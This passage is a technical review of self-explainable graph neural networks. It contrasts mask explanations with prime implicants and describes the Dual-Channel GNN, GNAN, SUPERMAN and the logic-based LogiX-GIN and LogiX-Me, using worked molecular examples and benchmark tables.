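The second definition covers the same graphs as the Extension Sufficiency Test, so none of the test's alterations can change the label of a prime implicant.

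One example is a network that answers "yes" if a graph has more red nodes than blue ones, given a graph with three red nodes, one blue node and no edges.

| Highlighted part | Answer on that part alone | Answer with the blue node added back |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No (0 to 0) | No (0 to 1) |
| One red node | Yes (1 to 0) | No (1 to 1) |
| Two red nodes | Yes (2 to 0) | Yes (2 to 1) |

One red node is a minimal explanation, but it loses its majority when the blue node is added back. Two red nodes keep their majority whichever other nodes are added back, and one alone does not, so any two of the three form a prime implicant. In general, a prime implicant for "yes" has one more red node than the graph has blue nodes, while a minimal explanation is always a single red node. A graph with 60 red and 59 blue nodes therefore gets the same minimal explanation as this one, which doesn't show that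 the blue nodes matter.

Trained networks have the same difficulty. GSAT and SMGNN both reached 99% accuracy on RedBlueNodes, a synthetic dataset with a nearly identical label, but neither network's highlighted subgraphs showed a clear pattern. Most of GSAT's edge scores stayed close to 0.3, its default value in that experiment.

### Labels for which a mask is enough

The two notions agree if the label depends on whether a motif occurs. For example, if the label means "contains a nitro group" and the mask highlights a nitro group, adding atoms back can't remove it. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the notions agree for any property of the form "there are nodes x₁, …, xₖ such that …", where the condition concerns only those nodes. Spurious-Motif and the usual account of mutagenicity both fit this form, which supports using masks for them.

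The theorem covers only graphs that have the property. If a molecule has no nitro group, neither does any fragment of it, so any single atom is a minimal explanation for "no nitro group". This is why a single mask is not very informative for the non-mutagens in MUTAG.

For edge masks, the proof also does not account for conditions that require a bond to be absent. Suppose the label is "contains three carbons in a row whose ends are not bonded to each other". Methylcyclopropane has a ring of three carbons with a fourth attached. A mask on two of the ring's bonds seems to show such a row because it omits the third. Restoring that bond closes the ring, and the three highlighted carbons no longer have the property. The result holds for motifs defined only by bonds that are present, and for node masks that keep every bond between the highlighted atoms.

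Rules about all nodes are harder still. "Some atom has a bond" and "every atom has a bond" are both true of 2-nitropropane, and any one of its five bonds is a minimal explanation for either, so the mask can't show which rule the network follows. Prime implicants do distinguish the two rules, because one bond is enough for "some atom has a bond", while "every atom has a bond" requires the four outer bonds, which together reach all six atoms.

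### Why networks don't aim for prime implicants

Prime implicants can be very large. A prime implicant for "every atom has a bond" must contain at least half as many bonds as the molecule has atoms. A single graph can also have very many prime implicants. If a graph has 20 red and 10 blue nodes, any 11 red nodes form a prime implicant for a red majority, and there are 167,960 ways to choose them.

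Checking one prime implicant without knowing the network's rule means testing every combination of the other 19 nodes, or 524,288 graphs. For this reason, Azzolin and colleagues consider both finding and checking them intractable in general.

Even a prime implicant may not be necessary for the prediction. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either one is enough to make it a mutagen, each group is a prime implicant, but deleting one leaves the prediction unchanged. A mask has a necessity score above zero only if it overlaps with every prime implicant, so here it would have to include part of each group. For the rule "some atom has a bond", the mask would have to include every bond. Stricter requirements on the subgraph therefore soon expand it to the whole graph, and the alternative is to express part of the rule in another form.

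### A readable rule beside the mask

The Dual-Channel GNN, from the same paper, combines two predictions:

f(G) = aggr(g₁(G), g₂(G))

g₁ is an ordinary mask-based network such as GSAT or SMGNN. g₂ adds up the original features of all the nodes and applies a linear layer and a sigmoid. If the features are colours, their sum is simply the number of nodes of each colour, and the layer's weights can be read as a rule about these counts.

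On TopoFeature, the earlier task that requires a cycle and at least two red nodes, one run learned a raw output of about 0.89 × (red nodes) − 1.3. This is negative for one red node (−0.41) and positive for two (0.48), so it implements the rule "at least two red nodes". The mask could then highlight mainly the cycle.

The function aggr is a small network that also gives each channel a relevance score. The risk is that it could use how confident the rule is instead of whether the rule holds. With a standard version of aggr, the average learned threshold was 0.17 red nodes, which doesn't match the task. Azzolin and colleagues gradually pushed the channels' outputs towards 0 and 1 during training, which raised the threshold to 1.23 (in practice, two nodes) and accuracy from 95% to 100%.

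The baseline for each combined network is the same mask-based network on its own. GOODMotif is a three-class motif task similar to Spurious-Motif. AIDS results are F1 scores, BBBP results are AUCs, and the rest are accuracies, all in percent.

| Dataset | GSAT | GSAT with rule | SMGNN | SMGNN with rule | Channel mainly used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | Rule |
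| TopoFeature | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 | Both |
| GOODMotif | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | Mask |
| AIDS | 97 | 99 | 97 | 99 | Rule |
| MUTAG | 79 | 79 | 79 | 80 | Mask |
| BBBP | 66 | 65 | 66 | 65 | Mask |
| Graph-SST2 | 86 | 87 | 86 | 87 | Rule |
| MNIST-75sp | 94 | 94 | 92 | 93 | Mask |

Adding the rule has almost no downside, but its gains on real data are within the variation between runs. It can help much more when the test graphs differ from the training graphs. On two shifted versions of TopoFeature, SMGNN's accuracy rose from 55% to 93% and from 75% to 98%. GSAT's accuracy rose from 81% to 87% on one and fell from 87% to 86% on the other.

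The last column gives some evidence about which tasks suit a mask. The network uses only the mask for the motif task, while counting colours needs only the rule. On the sentiment data, adding up word vectors works as well as selecting words. The column is less informative for MNIST-75sp, where the network may rely on the mask simply because a linear rule is too weak to recognise digits.

The AIDS dataset is the clearest real example of labels that a subgraph can't explain. Azzolin and colleagues gave every atom an extra feature with the value 1, so that the sum included the number of atoms, and penalised large weights heavily. In the runs that used the rule, the learned rule was roughly "at most 12 to 14 atoms", with an F1 score of 99. Highlighting part of a molecule can't show that the whole molecule is small. GSAT and SMGNN scored 70 and 68 in this experiment, but the heavy penalty probably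 lowered their scores, since both reached 97 under ordinary training.

However, a suitable task doesn't guarantee a good mask. On GOODMotif, randomly shuffling SMGNN's scores did not change their measured faithfulness, with or without the rule. On TopoFeature, the ratio of shuffled to original faithfulness fell from 0.65 to 0.04 once the rule was used for the counting.

### Scores that add up to the prediction

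Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, do without a highlighted subgraph. Their network, GNAN, gives every node a positive or negative contribution, and these contributions add up to the output. It learns one function fₖ for each feature k and one function ρ for distance. Each node i collects

h(i, k) = Σ ρ(1/(1 + d)) · fₖ(x(j, k)) / n(i, d), summing over all nodes j

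where x(j, k) is feature k of node j, d is the number of edges on the shortest path between i and j, and n(i, d) is the number of nodes at that distance from i. The prediction is the sum of h(i, k) over all nodes and features, passed through a sigmoid for classification. Rearranging the sum gives the contribution of node j:

c(j) = [Σ ρ(1/(1 + d)) / n(i, d)] · [Σ fₖ(x(j, k))]

The first bracket sums over the nodes i and depends only on the node's position in the graph. The second sums over the features k and depends only on the node's own features.

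Suppose a carbon, a nitrogen and an oxygen form a chain, with feature values of −1, 2 and 1 respectively. Let ρ be 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1 and 0 at distance 2. The nitrogen has weight 1 at its own position and 0.5 at each neighbour's, so it contributes 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 4. The carbon also has weight 1 at its own position, but it splits the 0.5 at the nitrogen's position equally with the oxygen, so it contributes −1 × (1 + 0.25) = −1.25. The oxygen has the same weights as the carbon, so it contributes 1.25. The total is 4, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.98.

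A contribution of 4 has a definite meaning in the prediction, unlike a mask score of 0.9. The signs also separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, as MEGAN's channels are meant to do. GNAN can express the colour rule exactly by giving each red node a contribution of 1 and each blue node −1. But c(j) is not the effect of deleting node j, because deleting it would also change the distances between the other nodes.

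GNAN gains this clarity by not letting features of different nodes interact. Suppose a network has to recognise two-atom molecules whose atoms differ. GNAN's output for C–O, before the sigmoid, is always exactly halfway between its outputs for C–C and O–O, so it can't be higher than both. An ordinary message-passing network can learn this task easily. For the same reason, GNAN can't treat a nitro group as a unit. A nitrogen's features have the same value whether its neighbours are oxygens or carbons, and only its position in the graph changes its weight. The formula also ignores bond types.

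GNAN came first or second in 9 of 13 comparisons with six other graph networks. On mutagenicity data, it was 72.2% accurate, while the others ranged from 64.1% to 73.1%. On NCI1, another set of molecules, it was 76.9% accurate, while the best network reached 80.5%. The comparison included no mask-based networks, so it shows only that GNAN often performs competitively despite its additive restriction.

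*SUPERMAN* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the restriction by letting a neural network process a group of features together. The paper proves that this makes the model strictly more expressive, but the model then gives only one importance score for the whole group. Within a single graph, the nodes' contributions are still added together, so the extension still can't solve the two-atom task. SUPERMAN can also combine several graphs nonlinearly, such as a patient's histories of different blood tests, but it then can't score those graphs separately.

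The extension defines a node's contribution as everything the node collects from the graph. In the chain example, this gives 0 for the carbon and 2 each for the nitrogen and the oxygen, compared with −1.25, 4 and 1.25 under the original definition. Both sets of values add up to 4, but only the original values show how much each atom's own features contribute to the prediction.

SUPERMAN predicted Crohn's disease from earlier blood tests with an area under the precision–recall curve of 83.9, compared with 83.4 for the best of eight other methods. For long stays in intensive care, the figures were 97.4 and 97.0. Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and again none of the other methods was a mask-based graph network.

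GNAN's learned functions describe its behaviour on every graph, whereas a mask covers only one. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps subgraphs as explanations but learns how strongly each class depends on each of them. The resulting ranked list for each class shows which subgraphs usually matter, but still not how they combine.

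### Layers that can be read as rules

Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025), in *On Logic-based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, object that influential nodes and subgraphs often fail to clarify how these parts contribute to the prediction. Their network, LogiX-GIN, has layers that translate into logical rules. Every node's state is a list of values close to 0 or 1, and each layer updates it in three steps:

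1. Add up the neighbours' states, which gives counts such as "three carbon neighbours".
2. Turn each count into a yes or no, depending on whether it falls within a learned range.
3. Combine these answers in a logic layer.

Ragno (2025), in *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, gives an example of the third step. For inputs of 0 or 1, let

y = sigmoid(5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.5)

The output is above 0.5 when the weighted inputs sum to more than 2.5. x₁ is enough alone, and x₂ and x₃ are enough together, so the rule is "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃". The weights can't be negative, so switching on another input never lowers the output. Each of these combinations is therefore a prime implicant of the layer. To allow rules with "not", the network also gives the layer the negation of each input.

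Substituting each layer's rules into the next produces a rule about the original features. In 2026, *LogiX-Me* (Palumbo, Ragno and colleagues) reported a typical LogiX-GIN rule for MUTAG: an atom has a carbon neighbour that is bonded to a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours. In 2-nitropropane, both end carbons fit this description. A mask could highlight the same atoms, but it wouldn't show that the rule requires at least two oxygens.

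A rule can still be too long to read. A logic layer with 20 equal weights that needs 11 active inputs has 167,960 minimal combinations, as many as the red-majority graph above. The ranges in the second step also repeat at regular intervals, so a function that accepts two to four neighbours might also accept eight to ten. This hardly matters in organic molecules, where atoms have few neighbours, but it could produce strange rules in social networks.

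LogiX-GIN is slow to train because its stacked sigmoids weaken the gradient. Ragno's team first trains an ordinary network, then trains the logic layers one by one to imitate it, and finally trains the whole logic network on the labels. Ragno also acknowledges that LogiX-GIN can only count nodes in neighbourhoods. It can't use edge features, so it can't tell a single bond from a double one.

LogiX-Me adds conditions on edges. Palumbo and colleagues compared both logic networks with an unconstrained network of the same design as LogiX-Me. The figures are accuracies in percent.

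| Dataset | Unconstrained | LogiX-GIN | LogiX-Me |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MUTAG | 71.6 | 81.1 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 82.5 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| NCI1 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| BBBP | 85.2 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| PROTEINS | 72.9 | 70.9 | 75.2 |
| Reddit-Binary | 94.6 | 85.6 | 87.8 |

LogiX-GIN usually stays within about three points of the unconstrained network, but it falls nine points below it on Reddit-Binary, a set of online discussion networks. Bond types don't clearly help, since LogiX-Me does better on MUTAG but slightly worse on the larger Mutagenicity and NCI1 sets. LogiX-Me's example rule for MUTAG requires a carbon single-bonded to a nitrogen that is double-bonded to an oxygen. A nitroso group, which has only one oxygen, would also satisfy this rule, but not LogiX-GIN's.

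The table has no mask-based networks either. GSAT also reaches 100% on BA-2Motifs. In the Dual-Channel experiments it reaches 79% on MUTAG, close to LogiX-GIN's 81%, although the two teams used different training procedures. On Mutagenicity, LogiX-GIN's 79.3% is well above the 72.2% that GNAN reached in its own tests. A network that can combine the features of neighbouring atoms should have an advantage on this task, but differences in data splits and tuning could explain some of the gap.
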